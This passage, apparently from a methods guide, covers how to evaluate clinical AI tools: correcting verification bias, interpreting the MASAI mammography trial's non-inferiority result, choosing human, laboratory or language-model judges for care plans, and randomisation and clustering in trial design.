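Weighting removes the bias but leaves the sensitivity estimate very uncertain, because it depends on the few missed cases that turn up in the random sample. In the example, the expected number is 6. The sample could easily contain 3, which would give a sensitivity of 82%, or 9, which would give 61%. The formula in Tang and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 83% for sensitivity, while the interval for specificity is less than a tenth of a percentage point wide. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing a sample of these 10,000 patients. Intervals for future patients would be wider.

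Testing 30% of the unflagged patients takes 1,874 more definitive tests and narrows the interval to about 61% to 77%. The team can also keep the same 937 tests but test a larger share of the patients whose scores fell just short of the cut-off. Suppose there are 1,000 such patients, and they include 40 of the 60 missed cases. Testing 304 of them and 633 of the other 8,370 gives an interval of about 56% to 81%. The gain is modest and depends on the score being informative below the cut-off. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, this kind of targeting did little when the score was a weak guide to which patients were missed cases.

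When a study finds very few missed cases, the corrected sensitivity is close to meaningless because a single case can change it so much. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagined a study of 500 people in which 40 of the 400 with normal scans have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if the biopsies find two cancers and 87% if they find one. Cronin and Vickers also recalculated a published study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a self-collected cervical swab. That study found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

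They then simulated 2,000 screening studies of 5,000 people each, in which 10% had the definitive test. The tool's true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all had the definitive test would have been about as precise. So the number to look for in a paper is how many missed cases the researchers found, which can be very small even in a study of 5,000 people.

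The correction also assumes that the unflagged patients who had the test were chosen at random, but in an ordinary clinic doctors choose them. Suppose doctors test 937 unflagged patients: 450 of the 600 who have a persistent cough, and 487 of the other 8,770. If 40 of the 60 missed cases have a cough, the tests will find about 30 of those and about 1 of the other 20. Multiplying these 31 cases by ten gives an estimate of 310 missed cases instead of 60, and an apparent sensitivity of 31%.

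A team that has recorded who had a cough can fix this by weighting each group separately. The 30 cases among the coughing patients stand for 40 and the 1 case in the other group stands for 18, so the estimated sensitivity is 71%. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* reports a study of cervical screening in Andhra Pradesh that used the same approach. The researchers offered a definitive examination to a randomly chosen share of the women who screened negative, then weighted the women with biopsy results within each combination of results on the three screening tests. The 670 women with biopsies stood in for all 2,331 in the study. Some women refused the examination, and the weighting is valid only if they were like the women who accepted and had the same screening results.

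If doctors choose who gets the definitive test on a hunch that nobody records, weighting can't correct the resulting bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) calls this "missing not at random" and gives the example of clinicians who withhold the test because of their own view of whether the patient is ill. Methods for this situation rely on assumptions about the untested patients that can't be checked from the data. A random sample, drawn by computer before anyone looks at the patients, is much easier to defend.

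If no unflagged patient has the definitive test, there are no results to weight. Screening programmes follow patients over time instead. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* uses typical definitions. A breast cancer counts as caught if a recall leads to the diagnosis within 6 months of screening. It counts as an interval cancer, and therefore a miss, if it is diagnosed within 24 months of a negative screen. Follow-up is safe and cheap, and it covers every woman who can be traced through records. But it counts a fast-growing tumour that began after the mammogram as a miss, and it overlooks a tumour that was present but caused no symptoms for two years.

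### Three more ways to get the wrong answer

Measured accuracy can be too high if the person making the reference diagnosis has seen the tool's output. For example, software with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% reads 1,000 wrist X-rays, 200 of them with fractures. It marks 180 of the fractures and 80 healthy bones. A radiologist then writes the reference report with the marks on the screen. She accepts 20 of the 80 false marks, and she overlooks 5 of the 20 fractures that the software missed because no mark drew her eye to them. Her reports list 215 fractures, 200 of which the software marked. Measured sensitivity is therefore 93% and measured specificity 92%, both above the true 90%.

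The remedy is to have someone settle the reference diagnosis without seeing the tool's output. This was easy for the Athens team, who ran the AI systems months after the patients had gone home. A team studying a tool in live use has to arrange it, for instance by having a second radiologist report a sample of the X-rays without the tool's marks. An expert who settles the reference diagnosis by reading the notes can still infer the tool's output from what the doctors did next.

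Early treatment distorts the measured accuracy of a tool that predicts something that has not happened yet. In the earlier sepsis example, successful treatment lowered the positive predictive value, and it can lower measured sensitivity too. Suppose 100 patients on a ward are heading for kidney injury and an alert catches 70 of them. Doctors stop a harmful drug in time for 35 of the 70. The records then show 65 kidney injuries, 35 of which had an alert, so the measured sensitivity is 54%. On another ward, where everyone ignores the same alert, it would stay at 70%. Ranking wards or software versions by live accuracy could therefore favor those where doctors ignored the alert. Teams should measure a predictive tool's accuracy during the silent period, and in live use compare what happens to patients with and without it. Fracture software doesn't have this problem, because the bone is already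 broken when the software reads the X-ray.

The disease may also be far more common in the study sample than in the clinic. The Athens study included 100 patients with heart failure and 100 whose breathlessness came from lung disease. The best system, ChatGPT Plus, named heart failure as the main diagnosis in 87 of the first group and 14 of the second, so 86% of its heart-failure diagnoses were right. In a clinic where heart failure caused only 10% of breathlessness cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 41% of them right. Zakynthinos and colleagues warn that their predictive values apply only to their balanced sample.

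The mix of patients matters as well as the proportion. All the heart-failure patients had the form in which the heart pumps weakly, and all the others had lung disease. Sensitivity and specificity could both be lower in a clinic, which also sees people with both conditions, people with a form of heart failure that is harder to recognise, and people who are breathless from anaemia or panic. The results also depended heavily on what counted as a correct answer. When the researchers gave credit for heart failure anywhere among a system's three most likely diagnoses, sensitivity was 90% to 97%, but the specificity of the ordinary ChatGPT fell to 15% because it listed heart failure for nearly everyone who was short of breath.

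### MASAI: a randomised trial of accuracy

The largest completed trial in this area is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran at four sites in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of giving radiologists AI support and having one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms.

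The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, here meaning breast cancers that came to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in *The Lancet*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind them:

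| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found, which is 338 ÷ 420 in the AI group and 262 ÷ 355 in the other. The screening counts match the detection rates in the trial's earlier report, which Sánchez (2026) gives in *Augmentation or erosion?* as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women (338 of 53,043 and 262 of 52,872). The earlier report also found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

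### Reading a non-inferiority result

The researchers designed MASAI to show that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse than standard reading, because a big saving in radiologists' time could justify the change even if accuracy only stayed the same. Such a trial must set a non-inferiority margin in advance, the largest worsening that would still count as acceptable. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval-cancer rates (AI group divided by standard group) had to lie below 1.20.

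The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed. The table compares this with some invented results:

| 95% interval for the ratio | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | AI support reduces interval cancers |
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | Any increase is smaller than 20%; there may be no increase, or a reduction |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | AI support increases interval cancers, by an amount the trial had accepted in advance |
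| 0.80 to 1.35 | Nothing firm: a reduction and an unacceptable increase are both possible |

At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. MASAI's confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer to 32 more. Whether 44% less reading would justify 35 more interval cancers is a value judgement.

The trial also met its margin only narrowly. The usual approximate formula reproduces the published confidence interval, and with two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82), it would put the upper end at 1.21, past the margin. This doesn't make the result wrong, since the researchers fixed the margin in advance, but people who treat the safety question as closed are relying on a narrow result.

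Much of the coverage claimed more than non-inferiority. ecancer's report, which credits *The Lancet* as its source, opens by saying that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes "a clinically relevant improvement" with a 12% reduction in interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, writes of "significant decreases". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is more careful because it gives the two counts, 82 and 93, alongside the 12%.

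The 12% difference between the two groups of women in the trial is real, but the trial can't show that AI support caused it. The p-value was 0.41, so if AI support had no effect on interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten. Confirming a true 12% reduction would take more than a million women, by the kind of calculation that a later section explains. ecancer's opening sentence is also wrong because the lower figure is for interval cancers alone. The AI group had more breast cancer diagnoses overall (420 against 355).

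The same caution applies to the claim that the remaining interval cancers were less dangerous. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these as descriptive figures. The gap is widest for the aggressive subtypes, but even there a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, which includes no difference. All three comparisons favour the AI group, which is encouraging, but they overlap heavily because a single tumour can belong to all three categories.

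### Why more detection did not mean many fewer misses

Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have dropped from 93 to fewer than 20. Even a 35% reduction, the favourable end of the confidence interval, would account for only about 33 of the 76.

Chance may explain part of the gap, because two random groups of this size could easily differ by a couple of dozen women with cancer. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing tumours that the next mammogram would have caught, and finding those two years sooner may help the women. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates of overdiagnosis from about 10%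 to more than 50%, depending on how researchers measure it. A woman with an overdiagnosed cancer may go through surgery and years of follow-up needlessly, and neither she nor her doctor can find out that the cancer was harmless.

Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity. Randomisation should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers, but a cancer is counted only if someone finds it, so the group with the more sensitive reading has more cancers counted. If all 65 of the AI group's additional cancers were overdiagnosed, removing them would leave 273 found at screening out of 355, a sensitivity of 77%, which is still higher than the other group's 73.8% but removes about half of the advantage. As with verification bias, the number of known cases depends partly on the test under study.

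According to Lund University, most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, but both useful early detection and overdiagnosis would produce such cancers. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two. If AI support mainly finds cancers sooner, the standard group should catch up at later screening rounds, and if it overdiagnoses, some of the excess should remain. *MRI versus Mammography plus Ultrasound in Women at Intermediate Breast Cancer Risk*, the protocol of another trial, calls for counting the excess cancers in the experimental group after four years. Sánchez points out that neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer were endpoints in any of MASAI's three analyses.

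The trial also tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A much bigger trial has begun in England and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What STARD-AI asks a report to state

A reader can spot most of these problems if the paper gives enough detail. STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is the general checklist for such papers, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for AI. The project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that much of the evidence on diagnostic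 AI had been published without AI-specific guidance, which made it hard for readers to judge its quality or compare studies.

A study that follows the core STARD guideline includes a diagram showing how many patients had the tool's verdict, how many of those had the reference standard, and why the others did not. It also reports the full table of verdicts against true diagnoses, with a confidence interval for every accuracy figure. Readers can then redo the weighting and count the missed cases used to calculate sensitivity.

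Authors must also state whether the people who settled the reference diagnosis knew the tool's result, how much time passed between that result and the diagnosis, and what treatment patients had in the meantime. They must describe how they recruited patients, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what the other patients had instead. Readers of the Athens study need these details about patients to see that its sample differs from the patients in an emergency department. Authors must also justify the cut-off score and say whether they fixed it before seeing the results.

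STARD-AI adds AI-specific items on the source and handling of the data, how the algorithm works and was tested, and whether it performs worse for some groups of people. Like DECIDE-AI, it covers only reporting. A team can follow every item and still have given the definitive test only to patients its tool flagged, but readers of the paper will be able to see this.

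## Choosing who judges a clinical decision

No single test can show whether a clinician wrote a good care plan in the way that a specialist's report can show whether a wrist is broken. For a child with a fever, the plan covers which tests to run, which drug to give and at what dose, what to tell the parents and when to bring the child back, and two good doctors may write different plans. Tools like AI Consult comment on all of these decisions, so a team that studies such a tool has to choose a judge, and the choice can change the result.

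| Judge | Cost | Blinding | Agreement between judges | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who read the notes afterwards | Moderate: one expert can rate many visits from anywhere | Easy, unless the wording gives the tool away | Often only a little better than chance | Taking a fuller note for better care |
| A clinician who examines the same patient | High: every patient needs a second consultation | Possible, if someone else handles the plans | Hard to measure, because usually only one such clinician sees each patient | Marking a plan down for differing from their own |
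| Laboratory tests | Low per test, but staff must also offer them to patients whose clinician ordered none | Unnecessary, since a fixed rule turns the result into a verdict | Not a matter of opinion | Covering only a few conditions |
| Another AI model | Very low | Easy | About as close to doctors as doctors are to each other | Missing what the note leaves out, and perhaps favouring plans like the tool's |

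### Experts who read the notes

Doctors who read the written record afterwards are the cheapest human judges. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) shuffled 79 treatment plans written by oncologists with 158 written by two language models. Five oncologists scored the plans without knowing where each came from.

Korom and colleagues evaluated AI Consult in a similar way on a much larger scale. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits and scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. OpenAI funded the study, made the model behind the tool and chose the physicians, but the physicians knew nothing about the tool or which visits had used it.

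Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the visits. Depending on the category, their scores were within one point of each other 66% to 78% of the time. That sounds respectable until one works out that two people picking scores at random would manage 52%. A statistic called kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

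Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Suppose two judges each find errors in 60% of notes. By chance alone they would agree on 52% of notes (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they actually agree on 64%, kappa is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.25. The physicians in Korom's study had kappas between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error, even though they had trained by video call and been given worked examples for every score.

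Agreement between reviewers of medical records is often low. *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits*, from a hospital in São Paulo, cites poor to moderate agreement in reviews that look for harm to patients, and adds that papers rarely report agreement. Agreement is better when the task is narrower. In *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, two paediatric emergency physicians rated the records of 178 children, and their agreement was fair on single items and good on the total score.

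Random disagreement between judges usually makes a useful tool look less useful. Suppose a tool cuts real errors from 50% of visits to 40%, and each judge reaches the right verdict on three notes out of four. Kappa would then be about 0.25. The judges will report errors in 50% of the ordinary visits and 45% of the assisted ones, so they will detect only half of the improvement. A majority vote of three independent judges is right 84% of the time and would show a drop of about 7 points. But extra judges can't remove a bias that all of them share.

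### Better notes or better care

Judges who read clinical notes share a bias because they can't tell whether a clinician never asked a question or asked it and didn't write it down. Suppose clinicians ask about drug allergies in 80% of visits but record the answer in only 50%. A tool then warns them whenever the allergy field is empty, and they start recording the answer in 70% of visits. The judges will see the omission rate fall from 50% to 30%, a 40% reduction in errors, even though the conversations with patients haven't changed.

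Clinical notes can differ substantially from the care given. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* collected studies that checked records against observation, audio recordings or actors posing as patients. In one study, the records included 83% of the blood pressure measurements taken but only 31% of the advice given on smoking and 29% of the advice on alcohol. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared the notes from 49 visits by American veterans with recordings of those visits. Only 31 of the notes accurately reflected the issues the patients raised.

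AI Consult lengthened clinical notes, to a median of about 600 characters by the end of Korom's study, compared with 490 without the tool. Errors fell most in history-taking (by 32%), where a judge can most easily assume that a question wasn't asked because the answer wasn't written down. Some of that drop may be real, because a warning about missing vital signs can prompt someone to measure them, but we can't tell how much from the notes. In the later randomised trial in the same Kenyan clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues also reported better ratings for assisted notes but no clear difference in treatment failure (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

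Fuller notes can also affect which visits judges are able to rate. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* audited 1,753 records, and its reviewers could not tell whether there had been a management error in 14% of cases or a medication error in 28%. If a tool makes more notes complete enough to judge, excluding the unclear ones removes different kinds of visits from the group with the tool than from the group without it.

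Counting how often clinicians revise their plans doesn't solve the problem. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) warns that busy clinicians often write down only the immediate next steps and, when they see a more complete plan, add steps they already intended to take. It recommends treating revision rates as a sign of how people use the tool.

Judges are less likely to be misled by the note from a visit if they also read later records. In *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, reviewers using the instrument, a structured form for finding diagnostic errors, also looked at up to a year of later records. A missed diagnosis often shows up there even when the first note reads well. Watching the visit is better still, but clinicians may object. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* reports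 that 3 of 12 physicians observed under a cover story withdrew over privacy when they learned the truth.

### A physician who examines the same patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had a physician see every patient so that the ratings didn't rely on notes alone. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers who had a three-year diploma. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan, including what to prescribe if a test came back positive, then wrote a revised version after a language model commented on it. Neither version affected the patient's care. A physician then examined the same patient from scratch, wrote a separate plan and gave the treatment. That evening or the next day, the physician looked at the test results and rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and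 B, without being told which came after the feedback.

The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. For the first few weeks, a software error always labeled the unassisted plan as plan A. The researchers therefore limited their analysis of the physicians' ratings to the 491 visits after the fix, 450 of which had usable ratings.

The tool was a success, judging by the health workers' reactions. After receiving its feedback, they changed the tests in 33% of notes, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of encounters, they said the tool had helped them give better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of encounters, but 56% agreed in the exit survey that its advice had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the gap arose partly because reporting an error meant explaining it.

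The on-site physicians saw almost no improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points lower in the assisted ones. The 95% interval runs from about 4 points fewer to 2 points more, so a large benefit is unlikely by these judges' standards. Assisted plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed medicine (down 2.5 points from 38%) or needed care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%), but tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. In 51% of cases, the physicians expected the two plans to do equal harm.

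The physicians also estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose under each plan compared with the physician's own plan. The scale's reference points included 5 hours for giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic and 28 years for failing to give the right antibiotic to a child in septic shock. The estimated loss averaged about 1,018 hours, or six weeks, for the unassisted plans. It was 147 hours lower for the assisted plans, but the margin of error on that difference was nearly 700 hours either way. A few life-threatening mistakes account for most of such an average, so 450 patients are too few to measure a change in it.

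The health workers changed many plans to little effect, partly because they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the model's good advice. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's and ran the model again, its advice on tests improved. Part of the problem was therefore missing information, which a judge who reads only the worker's note would also lack.

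On-site physicians are also imperfect judges. They compare each plan with their own, so they may mark down one that is different but equally good. They also interviewed patients who had already told their story once, which probably raised the number of errors they found in both plans. The assisted plan was always a second draft, and the doctors in the ALLIANCE trial improved on their second attempt even without AI. Such improvement would tend to make the tool look more helpful than it was, so it can't explain why the physicians saw so little benefit.

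### Order and guessing

After the software error in Kano, the study measured how much the order of the plans affected physicians' choices. Other things being equal, physicians picked the plan they saw second as the less harmful one 7.2 points more often than the plan they saw first. They picked the assisted plan only 2.8 points more often than the unassisted one. If they had always seen the unassisted plan first, the tool would have appeared to have a 10-point advantage, mostly because of the reading order.

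After seeing both plans, the physicians also guessed which one had AI help. Of the 390 guesses, 58% were right (95% interval 53% to 63%), so the blinding was imperfect. Another 13% of answers were "unsure". Physicians picked the plan they believed was assisted as less harmful about 16 points more often. When the researchers adjusted for the guess, the assisted plan's lead fell from 2.8 points to 0.6, and neither figure differed clearly from zero.

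That adjustment is hard to interpret. If a judge recognises the model's style and rates its plan generously out of trust in AI, the adjustment removes a bias. But if a judge guesses that a plan had AI help because it seems the better one, the adjustment removes part of the real effect. Asking judges to explain their guesses would help to tell these cases apart, because an answer that mentions a bullet-point style suggests broken blinding, while "it was the better plan" does not.

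### Laboratory tests

Opinions about a plan matter less when a blood test can show whether the patient had the disease. After the physician finished, research staff in Kano asked patients about symptoms and offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to those who might have them. The offer did not depend on either of the worker's plans, which protects the comparison from verification bias. Anyone without symptoms or a test counted as not having the condition.

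| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested under the worker's first plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested under the plan after AI feedback | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests for people without it, first plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| After AI feedback | 278 | 38 | 60 |
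| Physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The feedback removed 22 unnecessary malaria tests and added 13 tests for urinary infection and 23 for anaemia. Across the three conditions, it raised the number of cases the workers' plans would have caught from 19 to 20 out of 79. The one malaria case no longer caught was due to a worker misunderstanding the model's advice to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The share of patients who would have had the wrong treatment for one of these conditions did not change significantly either.

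The physicians' own plans would have caught 16 of the 79 cases, fewer than the workers' plans would have, but with far fewer wasted tests. A study that treated the physician's testing decisions as the right answer would have counted those misses as correct. In Kano the physicians at least saw the laboratory results before rating the workers' plans.

Laboratory tests also have limits. Between 8% and 13% of eligible patients had no usable result, often because they refused the test. The study also ran in the dry season, when malaria is rare, so its 15 malaria cases can't show whether the tool would help in the rainy months. And tests for these three conditions can't be used to judge the advice about a patient's blood pressure, which is what the doctors disagreed about.

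### Why two groups of doctors disagreed

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic physicians from Bayero University and Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital to rate some of the plans. All three had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them rated the worker's two plans for each of 59 patients, using the on-site physician's note and all the test results, without meeting the patient.

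| The same 59 patients | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change with AI feedback | 15.8 points fewer | 3.6 points fewer |
| Lead of the assisted plan in being judged less harmful | 25 points ahead | 7 points behind |

The researchers had picked patients whose unassisted plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful, or whose rating changed a lot between the two plans. That explains the 93%, so neither column describes ordinary patients. If anything, this selection should have made the tool look better to the on-site physicians, because some very bad ratings of the unassisted plan would have been due to chance and not repeated in the second rating.

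With so few patients, the size of the disagreement is uncertain. The two groups' estimates for any error differ by about 12 points, and a rough 95% interval for that difference just includes zero. Their estimates for which plan would do less harm differ by about 32 points, and the interval excludes zero. Agreement on individual patients was also poor, with kappas for short-term harm of 0.06 and 0.03 between the on-site physician and each of the two academics.

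When the researchers read the cases, they found that the difference came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The paper gives an example of how this can happen. A woman came in with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model advised measuring her blood pressure again and, if it stayed high, treating it before giving her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise it further.

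The academics may have been right to value such advice, because untreated high blood pressure does most of its damage years later. More highly trained doctors may weigh that risk properly, while a busy clinic doctor concentrates on the leg. The clinics had instructed the model to treat hypertension as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of severe heart disease, so the on-site physicians may have followed the same rule.

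The on-site physicians may equally have been right. They had talked to the patient and could judge whether she wanted to take a daily tablet for years, and whether she would. A drug she stops after a month gives her little protection. The academics may also have been responding in part to more thorough writing.

The study can't settle this, but a small addition could have helped. The on-site physicians could also have rated plans for patients a colleague had examined. If they liked the assisted plans better for patients they had not met, the difference would come from what they learned in the consultation. If not, their training or priorities would be the more likely cause. Measuring the patients' blood pressure six months later would be slower, but it would show whether the advice could have benefited them, provided some of them had followed it.

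### Another AI model as judge

A language model can rate every visit in a study for very little money. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, found that researchers who use models to judge clinical decision support do so most often for diagnosis and screening, followed by mental health. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes two methods, in which the model either scores an answer against a written rubric or splits it into separate statements and checks each one against a reference text.

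Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as their physicians. The models' kappas with the physicians were 0.28 and 0.31 on whether the history contained an error, compared with 0.26 between two physicians. The estimated benefits of AI Consult were also larger with the models' ratings, which showed reductions in treatment errors of 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% with the physicians' ratings.

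The models rated every visit, so their confidence intervals were much narrower, but a precise estimate can still be biased. The models may have found a larger effect because they judged more consistently, since random errors shrink the measured effect. Or they may have more strongly favored thorough notes, or advice from a model made by the same company. Their agreement with physicians doesn't show which explanation is right, because the physicians read the same notes.

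In Kano, GPT-5 rated plans more harshly than the on-site physicians did. It predicted short-term harm from 96% of the unassisted plans, compared with the physicians' 52%, and long-term harm from 57%, compared with their 9%. Its ratings showed no significant benefit from the feedback, but a judge that predicts harm from 96% of plans can hardly register an improvement.

A model judge is probably best used to extend human ratings. Physicians rate a random sample from each group, and the team measures how far the model's ratings differ from theirs in that group and corrects the model's totals accordingly. This will correct the error if the model rates assisted notes higher than physicians do, but it can't correct a bias that the physicians share.

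### A procedure for the ratings

1. Write the rating form before the study starts, with an example for each score, and name the judge whose verdict will be the main outcome. In Kano, the academics and the on-site physicians would have given opposite headlines.

2. Put all plans into the same layout, remove anything that mentions the tool, and let a computer choose which plan each judge sees first. Check the log after the first twenty ratings. The error in Kano affected 169 visits before the team had fixed it.

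3. Have two judges rate a random share of the visits independently, and send disagreements to a third. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for reviewing 4,000 hospital records, duplicates 800 of them. At the levels of agreement in the earlier example, 400 double ratings would pin down kappa to within about 0.1, while 59 would leave it uncertain by about 0.26 either way. Report the raw agreement as well as kappa, and follow *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* in describing how the team monitored the reviewers.

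4. When a judge has finished rating a pair, ask which plan had AI help and why. Report the share of correct guesses next to the main result.

5. Test the judges for a bias towards long notes. Take 100 ordinary notes and have a clinician add detail from recordings of the visits without changing any decision. Then mix both versions into the pile. If the longer versions get better scores, that difference is a rough measure of how much a tool could gain by improving the paperwork alone.

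6. Add at least one measure that does not depend on what the clinician wrote. It could be a laboratory test offered to everyone with certain symptoms, an audio recording of a sample of visits, the pharmacy's record of which drugs patients collected, or a phone call to ask how they are.

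## Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

Whatever a team measures, it needs a comparison group without the tool, and it should assign that group at random. It can randomise individual patients, clinicians, or whole wards and clinics. It can also randomise the date when each ward gets the tool, or the order in which each clinician works with and without it.

| What chance assigns | What the study estimates | What it costs | What spoils it |
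|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient or decision | The effect of showing the output for one patient, to clinicians who see it for others | The fewest patients | Clinicians apply what the tool taught them to patients without it |
| Each clinician | The effect of working with the tool for the length of the study | Perhaps 1.5 to 3 times as many patients | Colleagues share advice, and patients see more than one clinician |
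| Each ward or clinic | The effect of a whole team adopting the tool | Often many times as many patients | Too few wards or clinics for chance to balance them |
| The date each ward starts | The effect of adoption during a gradual rollout | A long study and a complicated analysis | Anything else that changes over the same months |
| The order of periods with and without the tool | The difference between the same clinician's work in the two periods | Few clinicians | Learning, or lost skill, that lasts after the tool has gone |

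### One patient at a time

In the cheapest design, the software randomly shows or hides its output when a clinician opens a patient's record. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) mentions a simpler option, using whether the patient's record number is odd or even. Random assignment is safer, because staff can work out an odd-or-even rule and choose patients with it in mind. Every clinician treats patients with and without the tool, so differences between clinicians largely cancel out.

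The main threat is contamination, where the tool also influences the comparison group. If the software has warned a clinician three times this week about prescribing antibiotics for a cold, she will probably remember the warning when she sees a comparison patient with a cold, even though the software shows her nothing.

Suppose a tool reduces treatment errors from 10% of visits to 7%. If clinicians apply some of what they learned from it to patients in the control group, errors in that group may fall to 9%, and the study will measure a gain of 2 points instead of 3. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting 2 points takes roughly (3 ÷ 2)², or 2.25, times as many patients as detecting 3. A larger study would measure the 2-point difference more precisely but would still underestimate the tool's effect.

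### Clinicians, and the price of likeness

The usual remedy is to randomise clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues did this in the Kenyan trial because they thought clinicians could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool from one patient to the next.

Each clinician then brings a cluster of patients whose outcomes are somewhat alike, because the same person treats them and many live in the same area. Ninety patients of one clinician therefore provide less information than ninety patients who each have a different clinician. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this likeness as the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. If 10% of patients have a poor outcome overall, an ICC of 0.02 means that clinicians' rates have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and an ICC of 0.0056 means about 2 points.

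A short calculation gives the price. Say that each patient's outcome has variance s², and that the outcomes of any two patients of the same clinician have a correlation equal to the ICC. The variance of the sum of m patients' outcomes has two parts. The patients themselves contribute m × s². Each patient also pairs with m − 1 others, and these m × (m − 1) pairings contribute ICC × s² apiece. Dividing by m² turns the sum into an average:

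variance of one clinician's average = (s² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

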